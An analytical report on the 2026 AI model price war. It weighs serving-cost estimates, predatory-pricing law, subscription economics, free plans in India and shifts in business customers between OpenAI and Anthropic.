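The developers attribute the price cuts to lower serving costs. If that is the whole explanation, costs and prices should have fallen by similar proportions, and every model that became cheaper to run should have become cheaper to buy. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that the company cut the full cost of serving by 20 percent by using Sol to rewrite its kernels, the low-level programs that run a model on its chips. Sol also improved speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses together. This raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15 percent.

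Together, these two gains cut costs to about 70 percent of their earlier level (0.80/1.15). Keeping the same percentage margin after an 80 percent price cut would require costs to fall to 20 percent. OpenAI says load balancing, which spreads requests more evenly across machines, also produced a large saving, but gives no figure. 研外之意, in *OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had found a closely guarded way to halve the cost of running models. Even if that saving came on top of the other two, costs would still be about 35 percent of their earlier level.

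It is even harder to explain by cost savings which models OpenAI made cheaper. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* presented the cuts as gains passed on to customers. But Sol, the model for which OpenAI reported the kernel savings, became faster on July 30 and no cheaper. Lower costs made the Luna cut affordable, but they probably didn't determine its size.

Competition that pushes prices toward marginal cost would explain the pattern better. It should produce the deepest cuts where customers have the closest substitutes, but not cuts below marginal cost. Luna competed with cheap Chinese models, and Woolf infers from OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro at the old price. DeepSeek had already made a 75 percent cut on V4 Pro permanent, which VentureBeat's *How DeepSeek's radical architecture is shattering Silicon Valley's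 token moat* attributes largely to cheaper caching. Google released two low-priced models just over a week before the Luna cut, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that customers were moving to Moonshot and DeepSeek by mid-August.

Woolf reads the whole sequence as tit-for-tat between OpenAI and Anthropic. That explanation fits August better than September 22, when neither company had time to develop a model in response to the other's, though either could have changed a price at the last moment. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business-payments company Ramp, told Nolan for *What AI slowdown?* (2026) that the price war was making it harder for both companies to profit from AI, as usually happens with new technology.

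A developer may also accept a loss to win future customers. Unlike predation, this can pay even if every rival survives, because some of the customers stay and buy more later. The clearest sign is an introductory price that rises on an announced date, as Google's do. Sonnet 5's price looked introductory until Anthropic made it permanent. Luna may also be a loss leader for Sol, since OpenAI suggests that programmers plan a job with Sol and carry it out with Luna. OpenAI's sales records would show whether new Luna customers go on to buy much of Sol. A low price can also pay for itself immediately if customers buy enough more. At Vercel, which routes customers' requests to many developers' models, the average price per token in October was 43 percent of its April level, yet total spending had risen.

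Predatory pricing differs from investment because it is profitable only if rivals leave or stop competing hard. The strongest evidence of it would be an internal forecast in which a loss-making price becomes profitable after a named competitor exits. Nobody has published such a forecast about the 2026 cuts. The plan reported in June was to win customers back, which is a normal aim for any competitor.

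A low token price may not drive out a better product. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) puts the cost of a representative business task, including staff time spent on failures, at $2.56 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $5.83 with the cheapest model it compared. PitchBook thinks Meta sells its Muse Spark model near or below cost because Meta earns its money from advertising and gains when everybody's models become cheap. Meta would then not have to raise Muse Spark's price later to benefit.

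### Estimating the cost of serving a token

Outsiders can estimate serving cost from the price of computing power. If a machine costs M dollars an hour and processes T million tokens in that hour, then

cost per million tokens = M/T

A server that rents for $24 an hour and produces 72 million tokens in that time costs $0.33 per million tokens. If demand keeps it only half busy, the cost doubles to $0.67. How busy the servers are therefore matters as much as their price, and a large developer that can keep them busy day and night has an advantage.

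Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes M or T, but many cloud companies host open-weight models and sell access to them. An independent host did not pay for the model's training and has no newer model of its own to promote, so it has little reason to keep selling at a loss. If the host breaks even and the developer runs a model of similar size at least as efficiently, then

developer's serving cost ≤ host's serving cost ≤ host's price

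The host's price is thus a rough upper bound. If OpenAI charges more than the host does, OpenAI is probably above cost.

Each inequality can fail. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the size of their models secret, so outsiders can't be sure which open-weight model is comparable. A host may sell at a loss to gain customers, using investors' money, or discount spare computing time. Some hosts store the model's numbers less precisely, which saves computing power but can lower quality. Cost also depends on the mix of work, because a long cached history takes up memory and leaves room for fewer users on each chip. A developer that charges less than the host may be selling below cost or may be more efficient.

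Developers' own prices for open-weight models are weaker evidence than a host's, since DeepSeek or Xiaomi could also be selling below cost to attract customers. In September, DeepSeek charged $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output on V4.1 Flash outside peak hours, according to Franzen's comparison. GPT-6 Luna was cheaper, at $0.10 and $0.50, so OpenAI could have lost money on it even if DeepSeek broke even. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 cost well over twice as much for output as DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro did at its peak price of $3.96. This suggests both sold above cost, unless they need far more computing power per token than V4 Pro does.

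On March 1, 2025, DeepSeek also published unusually detailed figures on its own costs. Over 24 hours, its V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them cached, and generated 168 billion output tokens. They used an average of about 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the chips cost $87,072 for the day, or 11 cents per million tokens, counting input and output together. Applying Luna's prices to the same traffic gives a rough idea of how much room OpenAI had to lower its prices.

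| Luna price list | Revenue from DeepSeek's traffic | Revenue divided by DeepSeek's cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, June 26 | $1,308,200 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July 30 | $261,640 | 3.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna, September 22 | $114,020 | 1.3 |

If Luna costs about as much to serve as DeepSeek's models did in early 2025, the 80 percent cut lowered its price from about 15 times cost to three times cost. To earn the same profit after serving costs, OpenAI would have had to sell seven times as many tokens as it would have without the cut, which is plausible only if it was about to lose much of that business. The September price was much closer to cost, and an error of a third in the cost estimate would put GPT-6 Luna below cost.

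Errors of that size are likely in both directions. The true cost could be lower because chips and serving software improved after early 2025, and Luna may well be smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It could also be higher, because the agents of 2026 send much longer histories and computing power was so scarce that Anthropic paid high prices for it at short notice.

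### What the law counts as predatory

American courts once gave much weight to a seller's intent, but a plan to crush a rival is hard to distinguish from an ordinary determination to win. In 1975 two law professors, Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner, proposed a rule based on cost in the *Harvard Law Review*. They would treat a price at or above short-run marginal cost as lawful and a lower one as predatory. A seller that charges less than marginal cost loses money on its last sale, and an equally efficient rival would have to lose money to match it. Because accounts seldom reveal marginal cost, Areeda and Turner accepted average variable cost as a substitute:

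average variable cost = costs that vary with output / units sold

Training a finished model is not a variable cost. A developer can therefore pass this test as long as its price covers the computing power and other expenses of serving the model, even if the model never earns back the cost of training it.

Computing power is harder to classify. If OpenAI has to pay for contracted machines whether or not it uses them, their cost doesn't vary with output in the short run, and almost any price would count as above cost. But when every machine is busy, serving a low-priced request displaces something more valuable, perhaps a better-paying customer or a research experiment. DeepSeek charges twice as much for V4.1 Flash at peak hours. Economists count the lost opportunity as a cost, but in 2003 a federal appeals court refused to treat forgone profit that way in the government's case against American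 Airlines.

The leading US decision is *Brooke Group*, from 1993. Liggett, a cigarette maker owned by Brooke Group, had introduced cheap generic cigarettes. It accused its larger rival Brown & Williamson of selling generics below cost to force Liggett to raise its prices. The Supreme Court held that a company bringing such a claim must prove that its rival charged less than an appropriate measure of the rival's own costs and was likely to recoup the loss through later high prices. The Sherman Act requires a "dangerous probability" of recoupment. The Court reasoned that low prices benefit customers if the seller doesn't recoup its losses. It accepted that a jury could find 18 months of below-cost sales, but Liggett lost on recoupment because Brown & Williamson would have needed the other cigarette makers to keep prices high as well.

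A claim against OpenAI or Anthropic would face the same difficulty. If OpenAI drove a rival out by selling Luna at a loss, Anthropic and Google would share the benefit of higher prices without having shared the losses, and each could undercut OpenAI when it tried to raise prices.

European law is stricter with companies that are already dominant. In *AKZO* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice considered a chemical maker that had used low prices to threaten a smaller competitor. The court treated prices below average variable cost as abusive in themselves. Prices above average variable cost but below average total cost are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The later judgments in *Tetra Pak II* and *France Télécom* confirmed that the authorities need not prove that the company could recoup its losses.

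Average total cost includes fixed costs, so training costs can count in Europe, which again raises the problem of dividing one training run among many products. The European Commission's 2009 enforcement guidance mostly avoids this problem by using long-run average incremental cost, which includes a product's own fixed costs but excludes costs it shares with other products. For Luna, this would include any training done only for Luna and exclude research that also benefited Sol. These tests apply only if the company is dominant. *AKZO* presumes dominance at a market share of 50 percent, and no developer clearly had half of the market for metered access in 2026.

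### When a loss now lowers costs later

Cost rules can condemn a seller that is building a more efficient business. Luis Cabral and Michael Riordan studied this in a 1994 article in *Econometrica*. In their model, two firms compete for buyers who arrive one after another, and each sale lowers the winner's future costs through experience, known as learning by doing. Let W be the value of a firm's future profits if it wins the next sale, L their value if the rival wins it, and c the present cost of a unit, with future profits already discounted. The firm gains from the sale as long as

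p − c + (W − L) ≥ 0

so it may charge as little as c − (W − L). Two equal firms may both sell below current cost, and neither needs to expect the other to leave. But Cabral and Riordan also found that a leader tends to extend its lead, so learning by doing can still concentrate the market.

In a 1997 article, Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan defined predation for markets where costs fall with experience. A price is predatory if a different price would have made the rival more likely to survive, and would also have been more profitable if the choice of price had no effect on the rival's survival. David Besanko, Ulrich Doraszelski and Yaroslav Kryukov developed this approach in the *American Economic Review* in 2014. They divided the incentive to cut prices into parts, including lowering the firm's own future costs, denying the rival experience and making the rival's exit more likely.

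Suppose OpenAI sells a million tokens for $0.20 that cost $0.25 to serve. If the experience gained from serving them saves it $0.08 later, the $0.05 loss is worthwhile even if every rival survives. If the experience saves only $0.02 and the other $0.06 of benefit comes from a higher chance that a rival will fail, the price makes sense only as predation. An outsider who sees only the price and the cost can't tell these cases apart. Besanko and his co-authors also found that the same costs and demand can lead to either fierce or mild price competition, depending on what the firms expect of each other, so the motive can't be inferred from costs and demand alone.

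Frontier developers learn from serving customers. OpenAI examined its live traffic to find poorly distributed work and to adjust its machines' settings for different kinds of request, and more traffic gives it more to examine. But much of the reported saving came from experiments that Sol designed and ran, which depend more on a good model and spare chips than on sales. According to The Information's source, OpenAI also feared that other developers would soon adopt its cost-saving technique if it leaked. The faster such knowledge spreads, the smaller W − L becomes, and the less reason a developer has to cut prices to gain experience.

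### How long recoupment takes

Suppose a developer loses $2 billion by selling below cost. After its rivals leave, it raises prices and earns an extra $0.5 billion a year. Four years of extra profit would repay the loss if money kept its value over time. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the present value of n years of extra profit is

0.5 × (1 − 1.1⁻ⁿ) / 0.10

in billions of dollars. Five years give $1.90 billion and six give $2.18 billion, so the developer must keep prices high for about six years. If the rivals take two years to leave, it needs seven years of high prices after that. If the plan has only an even chance of working, it needs about 17.

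New competition could also end the high prices early. If the chance of this is h each year, and the extra profit never returns, the expected present value of that profit is 0.5/(0.10 + h) billion dollars. That covers the $2 billion loss only if h is 15 percent or less. At 30 percent a year, the expected present value is $1.25 billion.

A yearly risk of 15 percent seems far too low for frontier AI in 2026, when a model typically kept its place on the price-quality frontier for only months. Bankrupting the developer of an open-weight model also wouldn't remove the model from the market, since anyone who had downloaded it could keep selling access. But it would stop the developer from making a better one, and old models lose their appeal quickly, so predation might still work, though slowly. It would be more likely to succeed if rising training costs kept new developers out, or if switching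 costs kept customers from leaving when prices rose.

Matthew Wansley and Samuel Weinstein, in *Venture Predation* (2023), argue that courts overlook a form of recoupment and should count the gains of a start-up's investors. Those investors can pay for below-cost prices, use the resulting growth to raise the company's valuation, and then sell their shares to people who expect it to dominate its market. The investors recoup even if the company never does. The later shareholders bear the loss, and efficient rivals may already be gone. Uber, which subsidised its rides for years before its 2019 listing, is one of the paper's main examples.

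OpenAI met some of the conditions for below-cost pricing in the summer of 2026. It had filed for a listing in the same week that its plan to cut prices leaked, and 研外之意 gives its first-quarter operating loss as $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion. The article contrasts OpenAI with Amazon's cloud business, which cut prices more than 100 times between 2006 and 2018 while it was profitable, and concludes that investors were paying for OpenAI's cuts. But the operating loss includes research and the cost of free users, so OpenAI could have made that loss while earning money on every token it sold to businesses.

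The upcoming listings also gave both companies a reason not to sell at a loss. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reported in October that both had to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sustainable. Venture predation works only if share buyers reward growth and overlook margins. Any buyer could read Anthropic's accounts before its planned share sale, and a loss on serving customers would have been hard to hide in them.

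### Judging the 2026 cuts

Anthropic's prices almost certainly stayed above variable cost on average after the cuts. The company kept about 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs in the first half of 2026. If it had then cut every price by 40 percent and saved nothing on computing power, it would have collected 60 cents for work that cost 15 cents to serve. A single model could still have sold below variable cost, but Opus 5.5 probably did not, because it remained expensive compared with most rivals and, according to Anthropic, took less computing power to serve than Opus 5.

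The evidence on OpenAI is weaker because the company has published no comparable accounts. The July price of GPT-5.6 Luna was probably above serving cost. GPT-6 Luna is the only model in the sequence for which a loss on each sale is a serious possibility, and OpenAI's records of chip time per token would show whether there is one. Without them, the most convincing explanation for Luna's low price is that OpenAI is competing with cheap Chinese models and can afford to because of real but smaller savings.

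Even if those records showed a loss, American and European law would probably allow the price. A US court would ask how OpenAI could keep prices high for years while Anthropic, Google and the open-weight developers were still selling. A European authority would not need to answer that question, but it would first have to show that OpenAI dominated the market for metered access, where it had been cutting prices to win customers back.

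## Flat-rate subscriptions and free plans sold at a loss

A developer that charges businesses by the token loses money on them only if it sells tokens for less than they cost to produce. A subscriber pays the same for any amount of use up to the plan's limits, so the developer can lose money on its heaviest subscribers even if its token prices are well above cost. It relies on lighter subscribers to make up the difference. Investors, advertisers or another line of business must fund free plans. Subsidised plans may therefore favour the company that can sustain losses for longest.

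### How a few heavy users turn a profit into a loss

Suppose that 100 subscribers pay $20 a month. Ninety of them cost $5 each to serve, and ten cost $200 each. The plan brings in $2,000 and costs

90 × $5 + 10 × $200 = $2,450

so the developer loses $450. It earns $1,350 on the light users and loses $1,800 on the heavy ones. With seven heavy users in the hundred it would make a profit of $135, and with eight it would lose $60.

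Raising the price may not help. At $24.50 the plan would break even if everybody stayed, but light users get the least from it, so they have the most reason to leave. If 30 of them do, the remaining 70 subscribers pay $1,715 and cost $2,300, and the loss grows to $585. Economists call this adverse selection, and health insurers face it when their healthiest customers drop out. A limit on use works better. If the developer capped each heavy user at $100 of serving cost and nobody left, it would make a $550 profit.

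Flat prices suit chatbots fairly well because people can type and read only so much in a day. Coding agents remove that limit because they can work unattended for hours, and one programmer can run several at once. In the example, just a few more subscribers doing this would wipe out the profit from all the rest.

### GitHub Copilot, from flat price to meter

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, runs the main website where programmers store and share code. It originally charged individuals $10 a month for Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Lost $20 for Every $10 Copilot AI Subscription* cites a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report that Microsoft lost an average of more than $20 per user per month early that year, and that some users cost it as much as $80 a month. If every user paid the full $10, the average user cost more than $30 a month to serve.

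The report relied on one unnamed person. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive until late 2021, disputed it, although he had left before the period it covered. Students could also use Copilot free, so if the average included them, GitHub may have lost much less on the typical paying customer.

By 2026, Copilot plans included a monthly allowance of "premium requests". GitHub (2026) explained in April that users could be charged the same amount for a quick question as for a coding session of several hours, and that it had absorbed much of the difference in cost. Neowin's *It's official* (2026) reports that a surge in use had already led Microsoft to pause new sign-ups for the individual and student plans.

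On June 1, 2026, GitHub replaced the requests with credits, which customers spend on tokens at each model's list price. It kept plan prices the same and included credits equal in value to the subscription price. Simple code completion remained unlimited. Customers who run out of credits can buy more, but they can no longer switch to a cheaper model at no extra charge. GitHub gave existing business customers extra credits for the first three months, and by late August it was giving individuals more credits than it had announced, according to ChangeRadar's *GitHub Copilot*.

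| Copilot plan | Monthly price | Credits announced in April | Credits in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $10 | $15 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $39 | $70 |
| Max | $100 | Not in the announcement | $200 |
| Business, per user | $19 | $19 | $30 |
| Enterprise, per user | $39 | $39 | $70 |

GitHub Copilot's business credits fell back to $19 and $39 on September 1. DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026) calculated this as a cut of 37 to 44 percent in included use. On the same day, GitHub began reopening business sign-ups to customers who pay by card or PayPal. It now charges them for each seat in advance, according to GitHub's *Upcoming changes to GitHub Copilot policies and billing* (2026).

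Light users hardly noticed the change, but heavy users had to pay much more for the same usage. *Combien coûte l'IA*, published on the French site Developpez.com, reports that some said they had used up a month's credits in a day. 许 cites an estimate from Reddit users that a single agent session can cost $30 to $40, as much as three to four months of a Pro subscription.

Customers did not leave in large numbers, as far as outsiders can tell. GitHub's technology chief, Vladimir Fedorov, told staff that June was the best month in the company's history and that use had risen sharply after the switch to metered billing, according to IT之家's *Copilot切换按量计费拉动需求，6月GitHub创史上最佳月度业绩* (2026). He gave no figures, and the temporary credits for businesses and the general growth of agents could account for some of the increase. Fedorov also thought GitHub would not need to raise prices much. Metering made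 heavy use a source of revenue, but that use still strained GitHub's computers. The site had dozens of large outages in 2026, and Microsoft turned to Amazon, its main competitor in cloud computing, for extra capacity.

### What a $200 plan is worth and what it costs

Anthropic and OpenAI kept selling large flat-rate plans to programmers. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) cites an estimate by Finout that heavy users of Anthropic's $200 plan get $600 to $1,500 worth of use a month at Anthropic's per-token prices. Finout sells software for controlling such bills, so it has some interest in making them look large. According to Anthropic's documentation, as 许 reports it, the company's coding tool, Claude Code, costs an average of about $13 per developer per working day, and less than $30 for 90 percent of users. Over 21 working days, that average adds up to $273, so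 even an ordinary full-time user could save money with the $200 plan.

It is tempting to conclude that Anthropic loses up to $1,300 a month on a heavy subscriber. But the token price includes Anthropic's margin. In the first half of 2026 the company booked serving costs of about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, the plan would cost Anthropic the following amounts:

| Monthly use at token prices | Estimated serving cost | Result on a $200 plan |
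|---|---|---|
| $273 | $41 | $159 profit |
| $600 | $90 | $110 profit |
| $1,500 | $225 | $25 loss |

These figures are rough because 15 percent is an average across all products and may leave out some subscriber use. Subscriptions probably earn less than metered access. If so, serving a dollar's worth of metered tokens costs even less than these figures imply, and the heaviest user in the table might be profitable too.

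When a developer's machines are fully in use, as Anthropic's apparently were in the third quarter of 2026, the token price is a better guide to cost, because a subscriber's agent may use capacity that a business would have paid full price for.

For a company that resells other developers' models, the token price is much closer to an actual cost. GitHub and Cursor pay Anthropic for every Claude token their customers use, less any discount they have negotiated. This puts them at a disadvantage against Claude Code, regardless of how good their software is.

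### Keeping subscriptions out of other companies' tools

Some programmers found that they could use an ordinary Claude subscription in tools that Anthropic doesn't make, and so avoid paying by the token. In January 2026 Anthropic began to block this in OpenCode, an open-source competitor to Claude Code, and in similar programs. Their users then had to buy metered access to keep using Claude there. On April 4 Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover use through OpenClaw, an open-source agent that many people left running around the clock, and began charging subscribers separately for it. In February, Google had restricted some subscribers for connecting OpenClaw to Google's coding service. OpenAI, by contrast, allowed people to use ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenCode.

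Anthropic said it hadn't designed subscriptions for the way people used these tools. This explanation is plausible, because a flat price works only if most subscribers leave much of their allowance unused, and an agent that runs all night leaves very little. An outside tool may also make poor use of cached input, which raises costs. Without caching, the million-token task that cost $0.84 on Claude Opus 5 would have cost $5.20.

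Anthropic could have controlled its costs without restricting which tools subscribers used. Its plans already had usage limits. If it measured use by serving cost, an inefficient tool would exhaust the allowance sooner, and a programmer who ran Claude Code all night would face the same limit as one who ran OpenClaw. But Anthropic would then have had to reduce everyone's allowance or sell a more expensive plan for constant use, and either might have driven subscribers to OpenAI. Blocking outside tools let it keep generous limits for customers of its own product.

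The block also protects Claude Code from competition. Suppose a programmer uses $900 worth of tokens a month. They pay $200 with Claude Code but $900 with an independent tool, plus whatever the toolmaker charges. Serving those tokens costs Anthropic perhaps $135, so it makes money either way, while an equally good toolmaker cannot come close to the $200 price. A flat-rate plan can therefore drive out independent tools even if the developer never sells below cost. This matters for the model market because tools such as OpenCode let a programmer move from Claude to GPT by changing a setting, while a programmer who has built a routine around Claude Code has more to give up by switching.

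Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. A company sells its rivals something they need, but leaves too little room between the price it charges them and its own retail price for them to compete profitably. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company can break the law this way. The US Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim in *linkLine* (2009) because the supplier had no antitrust duty to sell to its rivals and its retail price was not predatory. Even in Europe, a toolmaker would have to show that Anthropic was dominant, which would be difficult while programmers could subscribe to OpenAI's models instead.

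Cost control probably explains why Anthropic acted in early 2026, when agents such as OpenClaw were spreading quickly, but it doesn't fully explain why Anthropic restricted use by tool rather than by amount. OpenAI's choice suggests that such a restriction is hard to sustain without a lead. OpenAI was trying to win programmers back from Claude Code, and had more to gain from being available everywhere than from protecting its own tool.

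### Free years in India and offers to students

In India, companies gave away paid subscriptions. In July 2025 the telephone company Airtel offered its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, an AI search service that normally cost about $200 a year. In October Google and Reliance Jio, Airtel's larger rival, announced 18 free months of Google AI Pro, the paid version of Gemini. Bordoloi's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft* (2025) puts the value of that offer at ₹35,100, or ₹1,950 a month. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) reported that OpenAI was offering a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, to anyone in India who signed up from November 4.

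Developers have used similar offers to attract students. Google gave students 15 free months of its premium Gemini plan, according to 许. Perplexity made offers to students worldwide and to owners of Samsung phones in the United States, according to Scroll.in.

Whether a giveaway pays for itself depends on how many users stay. If a free year costs the developer s per user, and a paying customer brings in a margin of m a month for T months, the share of users who must convert is

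k = s / (m × T)

ChatGPT Go costs ₹399 a month, a little under $5. Suppose the price is $4.50, serving each user costs $1 a month, and those who pay stay for two years. The free year then costs $12 per user and a paying customer brings in $84 after serving costs, so about 14 percent of free users must start paying for the offer to break even. If serving a user costs only 25 cents a month, 3 percent is enough. Whether such an offer is a sensible investment or a large loss therefore depends on small differences in serving cost, and OpenAI does not publish that cost for India.

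Perplexity's offer has produced the most evidence, because it began first and closed to new users in January 2026. 中财网's *Perplexity印度免费AI一年后收入不降反升60%* (2026) gives figures from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. Perplexity had at most 2.6 million monthly users in India before the offer and 22 million at the peak, and still had about 14 million in July 2026. Its Indian subscription revenue rose by about 60 percent after the offer closed.

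Most of the 14 million had probably not yet had to pay, so this is weak evidence of retention. Someone who signed up in January 2026 had free use until January 2027. The revenue increase is better evidence, though the starting figure is unpublished, and revenue during the offer may have been unusually low because Airtel customers who would have bought a subscription could get one free. Sacra regards the increase as an early sign that users are converting, but adds that the data don't distinguish people who chose to renew from those whose plans renewed automatically. Some of the new payers may have forgotten to cancel.

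The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended in November 2026. The subscriptions renew automatically at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). OpenAI's head in India, Prabhjeet Singh, said that month that India had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country and twice as many as in January, but that turning them into paying subscribers was a challenge. He did not say how many paid, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026).

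OpenAI was evidently worried about cancellations. Kanchwala, in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, describes a discount of about 75 percent, to ₹99 a month for three months, for some people who tried to leave. It could appear after they complained about the price and named Gemini as their alternative. OpenAI is in a weak position there, because the earliest Jio customers keep their free Gemini subscriptions until about April 2027. Google can wait longer for its money, and OpenAI has to start charging while a close substitute is still free to millions of the same people. (Stored memories may hold some ChatGPT users in place, and Gemini's place on Android phones works against OpenAI.)

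For a smaller company, users can be worth paying for even if few of them ever subscribe, but only while investors reward user numbers. Nikhil Pahwa, who founded the Indian policy publication MediaNama, told Rest of World that the Airtel deal would keep Perplexity "in the game" and help it raise more money. According to Scroll.in, he noted that Perplexity's valuation had risen after the offer began.

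### Advertising as another way to pay

Advertisers can cover the cost of users who will never subscribe. Newspapers and search engines have long charged their users less than cost, or nothing, because advertisers pay to reach them. A free plan is therefore not in itself a sign of predatory pricing. In the ChatGPT Go example, advertising revenue of 50 cents per user per month would reduce the share of users who must start paying from 14 percent to about 6 percent.

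OpenAI extended its ads from the United States to India in August 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* reports that OpenAI expected more than 50 brands to take part in the first week. Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* reports that the ads appear below ChatGPT's answers for adults on the free and Go plans, but not for subscribers to more expensive plans. OpenAI therefore also earns advertising revenue from Indians who pay for Go.

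ChatGPT's advertising revenue is still small. *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimate that spending on ChatGPT ads rose by 165 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to nearly 0.5 percent of US digital advertising, compared with 43 percent for Facebook and Instagram together. If American companies spend roughly $300 billion a year on digital advertising, ChatGPT's share would be worth about $1.5 billion a year, or 7 percent of OpenAI's reported operating loss in 2025. Subscriptions are much more important so far, and in the same quarter ChatGPT overtook TikTok to become the world's highest-earning app.

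Advertising may also limit how many assistants can compete. Advertisers prefer large audiences, and selling to them takes a sales force and measurement systems that Google and Meta have spent two decades building. Perplexity was among the first AI companies to test ads, in 2024, but gave them up in February 2026. Sacra's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* (2026) links that decision to the size of its audience, about 100 million monthly users. ChatGPT has more than ten times as many. If 100 million users are too few to support an advertising business, a new assistant would need subscribers or patient investors from the start, while OpenAI and Google could keep offering theirs free.

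## Business customers that changed supplier, 2023 to 2026

Developers offer free plans in the hope that users will stay and pay later. Businesses already pay, and their payment records give a better view of how easily customers leave. If leaving is difficult, a company with an early lead can keep its customers even after it raises prices or its product falls behind. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI lost its lead among American businesses to Anthropic and then began to regain a little ground.

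### How the lead changed hands

Korinek and Vipra reproduce an estimate that OpenAI's models, including those resold by Microsoft, took 69 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, later surveyed companies about their spending on access to models. It estimated that OpenAI's share fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent. Programmers accounted for a large part of Anthropic's gain. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, about two months before OpenAI released its first competing tool, and Sacra regards that gap as a head start.

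Anthropic took longer to lead in the number of paying businesses. Ramp, the business-payments company, counts how many of its American customers pay each developer. Anthropic passed OpenAI in May 2026, by 41 percent to 39, according to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). Ramp publishes each month's data in the following month, so the payments may date from April. In July the figures were nearly 44 and nearly 40 percent.

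By late August the trade press was reporting a shift back to OpenAI, for example in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026). Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed much of the shift to programmers increasingly choosing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He thought Anthropic's Fable 5 had disappointed, partly because of its price and partly because of rules on storing data. Anthropic had told Fable's users that it must keep their data for 30 days, which some resented. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that users disliked several successive versions of Opus. Price cuts also slowed Anthropic's growth, separately from any loss of customers. Sacra relays the company's estimate that the cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

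OpenAI's recovery was small. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that businesses' spending on tokens grew 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic in October. If both monthly rates continued, the ratio of OpenAI's token sales to Anthropic's would take more than three and a half years to double. Anthropic's share of Ramp businesses rose that month to 44.8 percent, while OpenAI's stayed at 40.6 percent. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, grew fastest, from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, and Kharazian expects it to create a three-way race.

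OpenAI's share of Ramp businesses was higher in October than when Anthropic overtook it. On balance, then, Anthropic pulled ahead by adding customers faster, and many of them kept paying OpenAI. The October figures even give a minimum for the overlap. Only 56.8 percent of Ramp businesses paid for any AI product, so the share that paid both developers was at least

44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6 percent

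of all businesses, or half of those that bought AI. At least 64 percent of Anthropic's customers in the sample also paid OpenAI. Economists call the use of several suppliers at once multi-homing. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, in *Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, argue that it makes a winner-take-all outcome less likely. They were writing about consumers, but the argument applies at least as well to businesses that already have accounts with two developers.

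### What each measure counts

Ramp counts a business as a developer's customer in any month when it pays that developer anything (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). One employee's $20 subscription therefore counts as much as a contract worth millions. Kharazian reports that 1 percent of Ramp businesses account for 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the sample. In a sample of 85,000 that is about 850 companies, most of them venture-backed and in technology, finance or technical services. Anthropic could lose a few dozen of its large customers with hardly any change in its Ramp share, and losing thousands of small ones could have little effect on its revenue.

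OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models, publishes the number of tokens each model processes. In August 2026 the technology publication VentureBeat surveyed companies about which platform they mainly used to build and coordinate AI agents. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports the results.

| Source | Sample | What it counts | Main biases |
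|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | More than 85,000 American businesses | Businesses that paid a developer during the month | Leans toward technology companies and misses many large firms that manage spending elsewhere |
| OpenRouter | Customers of one routing service | Tokens processed | Its users chose a service built for moving between models; a cheap token counts as much as an expensive one |
| VentureBeat survey | 162 companies that named a main agent platform | Companies, whatever their size | Small sample; a platform may run another developer's models |
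| Menlo Ventures survey, late 2025 | 495 American decision-makers | Estimated spending on model access | The surveyor owns part of Anthropic; respondents may not know their exact spending |
| Company accounts | All of a developer's customers | Revenue | Mix businesses with consumers; developers record cloud sales differently |

Ramp's percentages cannot go into a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, because one business can appear under several developers. The VentureBeat survey avoids this problem, since each company named one main platform. OpenAI had 53 of the 162, Google 39 and Anthropic 18. Their contribution to the index is

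10,000 × (53² + 39² + 18²) / 162² ≈ 1,773

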